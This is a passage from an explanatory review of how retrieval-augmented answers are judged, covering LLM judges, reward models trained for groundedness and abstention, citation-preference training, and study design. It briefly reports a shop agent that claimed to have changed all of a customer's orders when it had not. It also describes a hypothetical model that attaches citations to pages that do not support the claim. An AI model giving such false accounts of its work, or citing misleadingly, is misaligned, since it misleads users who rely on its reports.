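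*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) collected reactions from real users of a personalised research tool, who needed its answers in a way that annotators don't. It then asked four LLM judges to predict those reactions. The judges had the same material as the users, such as the users' papers, along with six worked examples. For each output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one of them as close as possible in style to the disliked one. Always predicting "liked" would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time, and the judges did no better than this kind of baseline.

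Judges had different tasks in the two studies. An outsider can often tell whether a conversation went smoothly, but whether a report suits a particular researcher's project depends on what that researcher already knows and wants. The second study also made style a less useful clue. High agreement with annotators is therefore weak evidence that a judge can predict what users will like.

LLM judges may be worst at spotting the problems that a model wouldn't detect without user feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a language model revised answers with and without feedback from the user. Feedback helped it resolve 9 to 32 percent more cases, but LLM judges often preferred the revisions made without it. The judges were frequently wrong on the same cases that the model had failed to fix without feedback. Some of their other choices may have been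 reasonable, since a revision made without feedback could solve the problem and improve the answer in other ways.

### Judges for answers based on documents

A team that asks for one overall verdict has to decide what should happen when an answer is better in one way and worse in another. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, propose a fixed order of criteria for answers based on a supplied text:

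1. **Refusal.** If the text contains the answer, a real answer beats a refusal. If it doesn't, the refusal wins.
2. **Groundedness.** Between two real answers, the one with better support from the text wins.
3. **Completeness.** If both are equally grounded, the more thorough one wins.
4. **Conciseness.** If both are equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

Suppose a shop's policy says that customers can return goods within 30 days if they have a receipt. One answer says only "You have 30 days." A second answer also mentions the receipt, but adds that refunds usually arrive within a week, which the policy doesn't say. The first answer wins at step 2 and is never penalized for omitting the receipt, though a customer might well prefer the second.

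Xu and colleagues built a test called ContextualJudgeBench around this order. It has 2,000 pairs of answers, split between question answering and summarising. Some pairs come from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote a deliberately worse answer, for example by leaving out information or inserting needless quotations. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and was marked correct only if it chose the right answer both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and always choosing the first answer would score zero.

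The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3 percent. It chose correctly 96 percent of the time when a real answer should have beaten a refusal, but only 48.4 percent when the refusal should have won. On conciseness in question answering, it scored 15.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. The longer answers in those pairs averaged 281 tokens (words or parts of words) and the concise ones 116, so o1 probably favors longer answers, as many other judges do. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

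Judges also made correct choices for the wrong reasons. The researchers had GPT-4o read the explanations from six judges and check whether they had used the right criterion. When only correct choices based on the right criterion counted, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. This figure is uncertain, because GPT-4o scored only 45.8 percent as a judge on the benchmark.

Simple attempts to improve the judges helped little. Telling a judge exactly which criterion to use helped slightly, mostly with conciseness and with cases where a refusal should have won. A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three.

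### How RAGferee trains a judge

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models specifically to judge RAG answers. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and developers often use these scores to train other models. The qualities a reward model scores highly can therefore end up in the answers that users see.

The researchers started with questions from MS MARCO, a large question-answering dataset, and built their training pairs in four steps:

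1. They matched each question's source passages to full documents. If they couldn't find the document for a passage that the answer depended on, they marked the question as unanswerable. The remaining text was often still on topic, which makes it harder to recognise that the answer is missing.
2. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to sort questions by features such as subject and difficulty, then selected a varied set of 50,000.
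3. Models from seven families answered the questions, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer for whether it addressed the question, whether the documents supported it, and whether it declined appropriately.
4. They paired good answers with bad ones. A good answer had to address the question and have support from the documents, while a bad one failed on at least one of these. For unanswerable questions, a refusal beat any attempt to answer.

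This produced 5,000 pairs, and the researchers used 4,000 of them for training. The training method is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses to turn votes into scores. Here, DeepSeek-V3's labels and the researchers' rules take the place of votes.

The best RAGferee model, with 24 billion parameters, scored 75.2 percent on ContextualJudgeBench. The best general reward model, with 27 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs, scored 59.7 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent for this kind of model, because it scores each answer separately and the order of the answers can't affect the result. RAGferee also beat 70-billion-parameter judges, but they had to choose correctly in both orders, so the gap in scores overstates RAGferee's advantage.

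| What the judge should prefer | Best general reward model | RAGferee | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer, when the text contains one | 88.8% | 92.4% | +3.6 |
| A refusal, when the text has no answer | 23.2% | 81.6% | +58.4 |
| The better grounded answer | 76.8% | 87.2% | +10.4 |
| The better grounded summary | 61.2% | 75.6% | +14.4 |
| The more complete answer | 64.4% | 65.6% | +1.2 |
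| The more complete summary | 69.7% | 65.3% | −4.4 |
| The more concise answer | 43.5% | 76.5% | +33.0 |
| The more concise summary | 49.6% | 57.0% | +7.4 |
| Average | 59.7% | 75.2% | +15.5 |

Nearly half of the 15.5-point gain comes from cases where a refusal should have won. RAGferee was trained to prefer refusals in such cases, whereas general preference data contains few examples of them. RAGferee was hardly better at recognising complete answers, and slightly worse with summaries.

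The improvement depended on the documents. When the researchers trained the same model without them and without using the groundedness labels to choose pairs, its score fell to 56.9 percent.

### Whose preference the judge learns

The result reversed on RAG-RewardBench, another test meant to measure how well reward models judge RAG answers. RAGferee scored 61.5 percent and the general model 74.1 percent. RAGferee's score rose to 67.9 percent when the researchers removed the documents, which supports Coman and colleagues' argument that this benchmark mostly rewards general qualities of an answer instead of groundedness. But the reversal also means that whether RAGferee is the better judge depends on who decided which answers should win.

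DeepSeek-V3 labelled RAGferee's training data using the researchers' criteria for a good answer. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not check these labels against human judgements. Researchers also ranked the criteria in ContextualJudgeBench, putting refusals and groundedness first because businesses worry about false statements. That ranking may be sensible, but users did not choose it. In the experiment by Łajewska and Balog, participants often favoured an answer because it was clear or practical, even when it had weaker sources.

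Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, ordered the criteria differently for questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They dropped conciseness, which they considered subjective, and added correctness after groundedness. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides the winner, so a wrong answer that the passage fully supports beats a correct one that it only partially supports.

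A language model labelled these answers too. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs using labels from other models, 91.7 percent kept the same winner and only 1.2 percent reversed. The labels therefore don't depend much on which model assigns them, but this doesn't show that lawyers or their clients would agree with the labels.

Training on such pairs improved accuracy on the legal test by up to 25.6 percentage points. The gain depended heavily on balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Refusals are often short, so without this balance a model might learn to choose by length without checking the passage.

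### Training on people's taste in citations

Developers can also collect preferences directly from people and train on them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) did this for the narrow question of where people want citations.

Researchers took 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had marked with a problem, such as vague wording or an unsourced medical claim. They sorted the sentences into eight categories and paired sentences from different categories. Then 402 people chose which sentence in a pair should have a citation. Removing pairs with broken sentences left 2,596 choices.

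People most often wanted citations for medical claims. They chose a medical sentence over a vague one 75.9 percent of the time and over an unclear one 66.3 percent. Most other preferences were much weaker, and many were close to an even split.

The 11 language models tested agreed only moderately with people's choices. DeepSeek did best at 62.7 percent, GPT-5 reached 61.2 percent, and the smallest Llama model was at the 50 percent expected from guessing. But only one person judged each pair, so the study didn't measure how often two people would agree. If people often disagree about where citations belong, 62.7 percent may be close to the best any model could do.

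Some of the differences seem to come from Wikipedia. Llama 70B chose sentences that editors had tagged "Citation needed" 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for people. It had probably seen many such tags in training. Most models also chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. Ando and Harada say the same about sentences with people's names. People showed almost no preference for these, choosing them 51.7 percent of the time, although Ando and Harada describe them as a type that people typically want cited.

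The researchers then trained five models on about half of the pairs, using direct preference optimisation, and tested them on most of the rest.

| Model | Agreement before training, all pairs | Relative change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 50.0% | +11.8% |
| Llama 3B | 56.3% | +9.1% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | −1.6% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | −0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | +9.7% |

These are relative changes, so the smallest Llama probably rose from about 50 to 56 percent, still below the untrained Llama 70B. With about 1,300 test pairs, the two small declines could easily be due to chance. Preference training can therefore bring some models closer to people's citation preferences, but it did not help all of them.

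Participants saw only the two sentences and no sources, so their choices contain no information about whether citations support the claims. A model trained on these choices could learn to put a citation after "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", where people want one, but link it to a page about the drug's price, and the training would still reward it. Since citations can raise trust even when few readers open them, such a model might seem more reliable even though its answers are no better supported.

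Meeting one of the two goals can also lower a system's score on the other. Ando and Harada argue that too many citations can overwhelm readers, so a system should cite only the most important information. But citing selectively limits citation recall, the measure from the search engine audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang. If an answer makes ten factual claims in ten sentences and cites sources for only the four that readers most want to check, its citation recall can be at most 40 percent.

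## Why the measures separate and how to test a system

The studies described so far seem to disagree partly because researchers changed different parts of the system and asked different kinds of people to judge the results.

| Study | What differed between the answers | What the researchers measured | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Retrieved or random paragraphs | Preference | 20 volunteers |
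| Levonian and colleagues | How strictly the prompt tied the model to a textbook | Groundedness and preference | Nine educators |
| Samuel and colleagues | The search component (15 set-ups) | Coverage | An LLM judge |
| Łajewska and Balog | The material behind the answer, then notes about it | Trust | 21 crowd workers |
| Ding and colleagues | The citations beside the answer | Trust | 303 people asking their own questions |
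| Chiesurin and colleagues | The generator | Groundedness and preference | Annotators, and five people per question |
| Liu and colleagues | The whole product | Citation support and usefulness | 34 crowd workers |
| Miroyan and colleagues | The whole system | Preference | The public, on their own questions |
| SciArena | The generator | Preference | Mostly 102 researchers |

Krishna and colleagues ran the only study that changed just the relevance of the passages and then asked people which answer was better. Their volunteers had no clear preference, but the generator barely used its documents. Łajewska and Balog changed relevance for a third of their questions, but they also changed how much the passages covered, and they asked about trust. In the tutoring study by Levonian and colleagues, all three answers to a question shared one textbook section, so the lack of a link between relevance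 and rank tells us little about what people prefer.

Comparisons of whole products are the hardest to interpret because everything differs at once. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, even the sets of answered questions differed, because NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7 percent of the questions and the other three products declined almost none. NeevaAI's averages leave out more than a fifth of the questions, possibly the harder ones, although the researchers did not find that products that declined more often had better scores.

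### From a relevant passage to a preferred answer

Better retrieval can win votes through a chain of steps:

1. The search component finds a relevant passage.
2. The generator uses it.
3. The answer is grounded in it.
4. The answer is better as a result.
5. The reader notices.

A team that improves its search index changes only the start of this chain, and any later step can fail.

The generator may not use the passage, as happened in the experiment with random paragraphs. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), a paper on choosing documents for long answers, measures this step directly with the transfer rate, the share of the nuggets in the retrieved documents that reach the answer. Suppose a complete answer needs four nuggets and the documents contain three. If the answer includes two of those three, plus the fourth, which the model supplied without the documents, the transfer rate is 2/3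 (67 percent) and the answer's coverage is 3/4 (75 percent).

A high transfer rate doesn't prove that the generator used the documents, because it might have supplied the same nuggets without them. Running the same questions without documents would show how many nuggets it supplies anyway. Labelling errors can also lower the rate, because a generator can't pass on a nugget that was wrongly labelled as being in the documents. For one of the paper's two collections, a language model labelled which documents contained which nuggets, and human assessments did not confirm about three in ten of its matches.

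A passage can also be relevant without answering the question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test of three commercial products. On questions not designed to expose gaps in the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70, out of 3,000 each. Most of the wrong answers came with retrieved sources attached. According to the paper, the search found material that didn't answer the question, and the model answered anyway. This is plausible, but the data show only that the search returned something, not whether it contained the answer.

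CustomGPT.ai declined to answer these questions 289 times, and 258 of those refusals followed a search that returned no citations. A user who gets a refusal will probably vote differently from one who gets a confident mistake, even if the search failed in both cases.

An answer can be grounded in its sources without being better. For example, Bing Chat answered a question about society by accurately paraphrasing pages about biological evolution. Even a better answer wins votes only if readers can tell it is better, which is hard when they seldom check the sources.

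Zhang and colleagues want developers to judge documents by how much they improve the generated answer. That improvement is often easier to measure than usefulness to a person. This approach connects retrieval to answer quality, but a team that measures improvement by correctness alone still won't know whether readers notice it.

A model can also answer well from its training, without relevant retrieved documents. According to *CoverageBench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, the generator has no opportunity to include a piece of information that the search missed. That is true of a company's refund policy that wasn't in the model's training data, but not of prealgebra, which the model learned in training.

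### Multiplying the links

Suppose relevance affects preference only through the chain, and every step is linear, meaning that a given rise in one measure always brings the same average change in the next. Then the correlation between relevance and preference is the product of the correlations between each measure and the next.

To see why, put relevance (x), groundedness (g) and preference (p) on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

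g = a × x + noise

p = b × g + noise

Here a is the correlation between relevance and groundedness, and b is the correlation between groundedness and preference. Substituting for g gives p = ab × x + noise. If the noise in each step is unrelated to everything before it, the correlation between relevance and preference is ab.

In the tutoring study, relevance correlated with groundedness at 0.56, and groundedness correlated with rank at −0.08. The product of these correlations is about −0.04. Because 1 is the best rank, the negative sign suggests a very slight preference for answers based on relevant sections, but one far too small for a study of 51 questions to detect.

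This product is only an illustration, because the 0.56 correlation covers answers from all three prompts, while the −0.08 covers only the low-guidance answers. The −0.08 is also less certain than its p-value of 0.29 suggests. That p-value is consistent with treating the 174 rankings as independent, but they cover only 51 questions. Counting each question once gives a 95 percent interval from −0.35 to 0.20, which is compatible with a moderate preference for grounded answers.

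Relevance can correlate weakly with the reader's preference even when the correlation at each step between them is strong. If each of the four steps after retrieval had a correlation of 0.7, the overall correlation would be 0.7⁴, or 0.24.

Real systems don't fully meet either assumption. Relevance can affect votes more directly, for example when an irrelevant passage makes the model decline to answer. The steps also aren't linear. Replacing an off-topic passage with an on-topic one may do nothing, or even mislead the model, while a passage that contains the answer may help a great deal. Easy questions also tend to have good passages and good answers, which creates a correlation even if the model ignores the passages. The real correlation can therefore be higher or lower than the product.

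### How noise and small samples hide an effect

When raters disagree, correlations usually look smaller than they really are. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences instead of rating errors. If the errors in two measures are unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.30 × 0.6, or 0.18.

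A reliability of about 0.6 is realistic for this kind of study. The relevance graders in Levonian and colleagues' study had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40. If that is roughly the reliability of one grader, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.40 / (1 + 2 × 0.40), or 0.67.

The formula fails when the errors are related, as they may be in the tutoring study, where some people graded both relevance and groundedness. Related errors can make a correlation too large instead of too small.

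A small sample makes it harder still to detect a correlation that noise has already shrunk. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power, which means that the study would detect a real effect four times out of five. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of questions needed to detect a correlation r is about:

n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

Artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is close to r when r is small. With 51 questions, a study has 80 percent power only if the correlation is at least about 0.38. Detecting a correlation of 0.18 takes about 240 questions, and a study with 51 would miss it three times out of four. If the ratings had no errors, the observed correlation would be the full 0.30, and 85 questions would be enough. Clearer instructions or more raters per answer can therefore help as much as adding many questions.

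Votes are noisy too. On Search Arena, experts and users agreed on 68 percent of the pairs, leaving out ties. Suppose every pair has one better answer, and that experts and users each recognise it with the same probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is p = 0.8, so a system that gives the better answer to 70 percent of questions would win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent of the votes. At SciArena's 82 percent agreement, p is 0.9 and the same system would win 66 percent. But some of this disagreement isn't error, because users may want something an expert can't guess from the question.

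Researchers can estimate this noise only if several people judge the same pair. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that the human evaluations by Krishna and colleagues and by the makers of WebGPT had only one judgement per comparison.

### Results for questions and for systems

A correlation also depends on what each data point represents. Relevance can be related to answer quality in three ways, and each matters for a different decision:

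- Within a question, does a more relevant passage lead to a better answer? This matters for choosing what to put in the prompt.
- Across questions, do those with more relevant passages get better answers? This can help a team decide which answers to check by hand.
- Across systems, do those with better search give better answers on average? This matters for choosing a search component.

Relevance and usefulness can be negatively correlated within each question but positively correlated across all questions. Suppose an easy question has passages with relevance grades of 2 and 3, and people rate the resulting answers 4.6 and 4.4 for usefulness. A hard question has passages graded 0 and 1, and people rate those answers 3.2 and 3.0. For both questions, the more relevant passage led to a slightly less useful answer. But across all four answers, relevance and usefulness correlate at +0.82, because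 the easy question has more relevant passages and more useful answers.

The audit by Liu and colleagues is a real example of such a reversal. Citation accuracy was negatively correlated with usefulness across the four products but positively correlated with it across types of question, so a team could cite the audit for either conclusion.

Samuel and colleagues found a milder difference. Relevance predicted the coverage of individual reports less well than it predicted the average coverage of a search set-up. Their results for individual reports mix differences between requests with differences between set-ups, because each of the 19 requests appears 15 times. To find out whether better search improves a given report, a researcher would calculate the correlation between relevance and coverage separately for each request and average the results.

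Teams often choose a search component by its score on a public benchmark, whose questions may be quite unlike those their users ask. Samuel and colleagues compared relevance scores on short web questions with the coverage of reports on news topics. Across the 15 set-ups, the correlation was 0.90 for the pipeline that searched once, but only 0.09 for LangGraph, which writes its own follow-up queries. A benchmark score can therefore be a good guide for a simple system and almost useless for one like LangGraph.

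### An experiment that tests each step

To find out whether relevance affects preference, and where the effect gets lost, a team could have the same generator write four answers to each question, one for each combination of two passages and two prompts.

The relevant passage should contain the answer. The irrelevant one should be on a similar topic but not contain the answer, since search components often retrieve such passages by mistake. The strict prompt would require the model to use the passage, and the loose one would let the model ignore it. The two prompts should otherwise be worded identically, which they were not in the tutoring study.

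The table shows invented usefulness ratings from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage | Gain from relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Loose | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

In this example, relevance matters three times as much under the strict prompt, because the loose prompt lets the model draw on its training. The loose prompt scores 0.2 points higher than the strict one with a relevant passage and 1.4 points higher with an irrelevant one. Levonian and colleagues suspected that a pattern like this explained their rankings.

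The team would then measure four things. For groundedness, raters would compare every answer with both passages, including the one the generator never saw. If the relevant passage supports the answers equally well whether or not the generator received it, the generator probably didn't use it. For correctness, people who know the subject would mark each answer as right, wrong or declined. Refusals need their own category because readers may treat them differently from mistakes.

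To measure blind preference, people who did not rate groundedness would compare pairs of answers that contain no citations or phrases such as "according to the textbook". Using separate raters keeps the errors in the two sets of ratings unrelated. Each pair should differ only in the passage or only in the prompt.

The same people would then read the passages and vote again. The experiment by Łajewska and Balog is a useful model, with some changes. Their participants could change their first choices after seeing the explanations, although they were told not to, so the program should lock the blind vote. A control group should vote twice without seeing the passages, to show how many people change their minds anyway. Participants should also see the passages themselves instead of a note about what is wrong with an answer.

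The way researchers treat people who don't open a source can affect a study's results. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information with 54 people in each group, enough for 80 percent power to detect a medium-sized effect. It excluded cases in which participants appeared not to have used the information. This is reasonable for measuring how much a source helps someone who reads it, but it could overstate the benefit to users as a whole, because people who open sources may be more careful in general. Showing the passage to everyone would avoid that problem.

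The vote after checking shows what people would prefer if they had read the evidence, but most users don't read it. WebGPT's raters could consult evidence documents while judging, so their choices are closer to this vote than to a blind one. A company that wants to predict its users' choices should rely on the blind vote, or on one in which raters see citations as they appear in its product.

To detect a 60 percent share of the blind votes with 80 percent power, the team needs about 194 votes, excluding ties, each on a different question. Detecting a 55 percent share takes about 783. Testing whether relevance matters more under one prompt than under the other takes about four times as many votes as testing for a single effect of the same size.

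The team can save money by measuring groundedness and correctness before it recruits voters. The pattern of results then suggests what to fix.

| Effect of switching to the relevant passage | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer no better than before | The generator ignores the passage | Change the prompt or the generator |
| It supports the answer better, but correctness stays the same | The model already knew the answer | Test questions that need the documents |
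| Correctness improves, but blind votes don't | Readers can't tell which answer is right | Show the evidence beside each claim |
| Only the votes after checking improve | Readers value the support once they see it | Make sources easier to read |

Preference can also rise without any change in correctness, for instance because a passage supplies a good example. Testing in this order saves money, but the team would miss such a gain if it stopped as soon as correctness failed to improve. A small set of blind votes is therefore still worthwhile.

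### Weighted scores and minimum levels

After such a test, a team may still have to choose between a popular system and a better supported one. Suppose system A beats system B by 60 percent of the votes to 40, but the documents support 70 percent of A's statements and 95 percent of B's.

The team could take a weighted average, where w is the weight on votes:

score = w × votes + (1 − w) × support

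A ranks above B when 60w + 70(1 − w) is greater than 40w + 95(1 − w), where w is the weight given to votes. This simplifies to 45w > 25, so A wins only if w is more than about 0.56. With equal weights, B wins by 67.5 to 65.

The team can't determine the right weight from the test, and that weight depends on how the measures are scaled. If the team rescales both measures so that the better system on each gets 100 and the worse one gets 0, the weight at which the two systems tie moves from 0.56 to 0.5. Vote share also depends on the opponent, so B might win 70 percent of its votes with the same answers against a weaker system.

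The ranking also depends on the type of average. Liu and colleagues combined citation recall and precision with a harmonic mean, which falls closer to the lower of the two scores. The harmonic mean of votes and support is 2 × 60 × 70 / (60 + 70), or 64.6, for A and 56.3 for B. A now ranks first, although both measures still count equally.

The team could set a minimum level of support and choose the most popular system that reaches it, instead of averaging. Only B qualifies at a minimum of 90 percent, but at 65 percent both qualify and the team would choose A because it is more popular. Under this rule, a friendlier tone can't compensate for too many unsupported statements. Setting the minimum means deciding how many unsupported statements in a hundred are acceptable, a question that a manager or regulator can understand.

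If the minimum is 90 percent support, a system with 89 percent would fail and one with 90 percent would pass, even if users liked the first far more and the difference was due to chance. If raters check 200 independent statements and find that 90 percent have support, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. A cautious team would require the lower end of that range to meet the minimum.

The choice of checker can matter even more. If at least 80 percent of claims needed support, Reddit's answer tool would pass under one of the two automatic checkers that examined its claims and fail under the other. An average can also hide a serious mistake, since a medical answer could have support for 95 percent of its statements but not for the dose.

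### Which goal should come first

Preference is valuable as a goal because users know what they want. A well-supported answer is of little use if it misses the point of the question or the reader can't follow it. People may also like an answer for good reasons that groundedness raters don't record, such as an example that makes an idea clear.

People can be satisfied with a wrong answer. *GAUGE* includes a tutoring conversation about 11 players who each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then confirmed a total of 165 instead of 330 (11 × 30). The conversation still counted as satisfying. In another conversation, a shop's agent said it had changed all the customer's pending orders, but it had left one unchanged. Human judges gave the exchange 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction.

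These cases support treating correctness as a requirement. The argument for also requiring groundedness is that nobody can check the truth of every answer in advance, but a team can check whether its documents support what the system writes. Readers also seldom open the sources, so their votes provide little protection against unsupported claims.

Groundedness can't replace correctness, though, because the document itself may be wrong. A strict groundedness requirement may also reward systems for copying passages or declining to answer too often, and it can reduce the votes a system gets, as the strict prompt did in the tutoring study.

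The right balance therefore depends on what people use the system for. Łajewska and Balog recommend source-based explanations mainly for factual subjects, because some participants saw no need for sources on matters of taste. For film recommendations, a team could reasonably choose the answers people prefer, as long as they describe the films accurately. For questions about a company's refund policy, the policy document determines the correct answer, so a high minimum for groundedness makes sense.

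A maths tutor differs again because an explanation can be correct and helpful without appearing in the textbook. Its developers could set a strict limit on mathematical errors and a looser one on departures from the curriculum, then choose the system that helps pupils learn most from those that meet both limits. Levonian and colleagues warn that the best response for teaching may not be the one a pupil prefers at the time, so pupils' votes would be a poor substitute for testing what they had learned.
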